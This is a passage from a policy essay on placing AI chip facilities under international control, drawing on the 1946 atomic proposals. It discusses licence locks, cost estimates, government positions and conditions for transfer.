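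The planners of 1946 recognised a version of this problem, which was one reason they didn't want a total monopoly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, supervise the authority much as congressional committees supervise American agencies. This kind of supervision is sensible but slow. A forbidden training run may take only a month, so a committee that reviews the previous year's activity could miss it until after it had finished.

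Giving the international body only the power to refuse licences would be safer, because key holders with no chips of their own can't train anything. But if jobs need four signatures out of five, any two key holders can block them, and if every job needs a licence, those two could shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems. Licences should therefore apply only to jobs big enough to break the limit, and chips should still be able to run smaller jobs when a licence expires.

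Limited mandates tend to grow, however. Once governments have a working lock on half the world's AI chips, some will want to use it against tax evaders or political opponents. The agreement could require every member to ratify any new use and let outside inspectors examine the operator. The chips could still enforce broader rules, so anyone who distrusts most of the member governments has good reason to oppose the arrangement. The alternative carries a similar risk, since a few companies and two governments already control much of the world's AI computing.

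### Consent of owners and governments

Owners of AI facilities would lose more under international operation than most owners of atomic facilities would have in 1946, when governments ran the main plants. Buying the 30 million H100-equivalents in those 300 sites would cost about $930 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The chips would probably cost less than that, because newer ones provide more computing for the money, but the owners would also want compensation for buildings and lost profits.

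A veto over large jobs would be much cheaper. If it left chips idle 1% more of the time, fully compensating all 300 sites for that idle time would cost about $5 billion a year at the earlier rental price. Companies might accept this arrangement if their competitors faced the same rule. But the $5 billion doesn't cover what a company would lose if the veto stopped it from training the model it had planned its business around.

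Payment has persuaded a government to give up dangerous material before. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium for use in power stations and sold it to the United States for about $17 billion. But Russia was short of money and had far more of this uranium than it needed, and neither is true of the United States or China with AI chips.

The public positions of the United States and China are both far from supporting international operation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump has taken a similar position, and the "joint guardrails" he announced after meeting Xi had no binding text. China is more favourable to international institutions and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization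 in July 2025. But the accompanying action plan lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, and China hasn't publicly offered to put its own data centres under foreign managers.

Positions can change after a shock. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical proposals gained support in 1945 and 1946 because the bomb had frightened people and the war had discredited ordinary politics, but much of that support was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, wanted international control only if the United States didn't have to compromise much. After an AI accident, governments might similarly be willing to sign something ambitious for several months, and then regret it for years. Supporters would do better to have a narrow plan ready, with compensation and guaranteed supply already worked out, than to ask frightened governments for a world authority.

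### Before a transfer, and after it

Before a facility changes hands, the parties should settle:

- what each side gives up at every stage, and what it gets back if the other side stops
- which jobs the operator may refuse, and who must agree to any new power
- where the keys are, and what happens to the chips if the host seizes the site
- what happens when the board misses a deadline
- who may see designs and code, and where those people may work afterwards
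- how much owners receive, and where members get computing time if the site closes to them
- how often a skilled team can get past the locks in a trial

The facility should return to a national operator under inspection if:

- inspectors or better locks can now stop misuse in time
- the board has gone a year without appointing a permanent manager
- uncontrolled suppliers can fill a cluster large enough to break the limit, and their governments won't join
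- outside tests show that the operator is two years behind
- the operator has used its powers for something the agreement doesn't allow

A seizure or a forbidden job shouldn't be on the second list, because a host could then get its data centre back by breaking the rules. After either one, the licences should lapse, and the chips should stay off until inspectors have counted them and the members have agreed on who will run the site.
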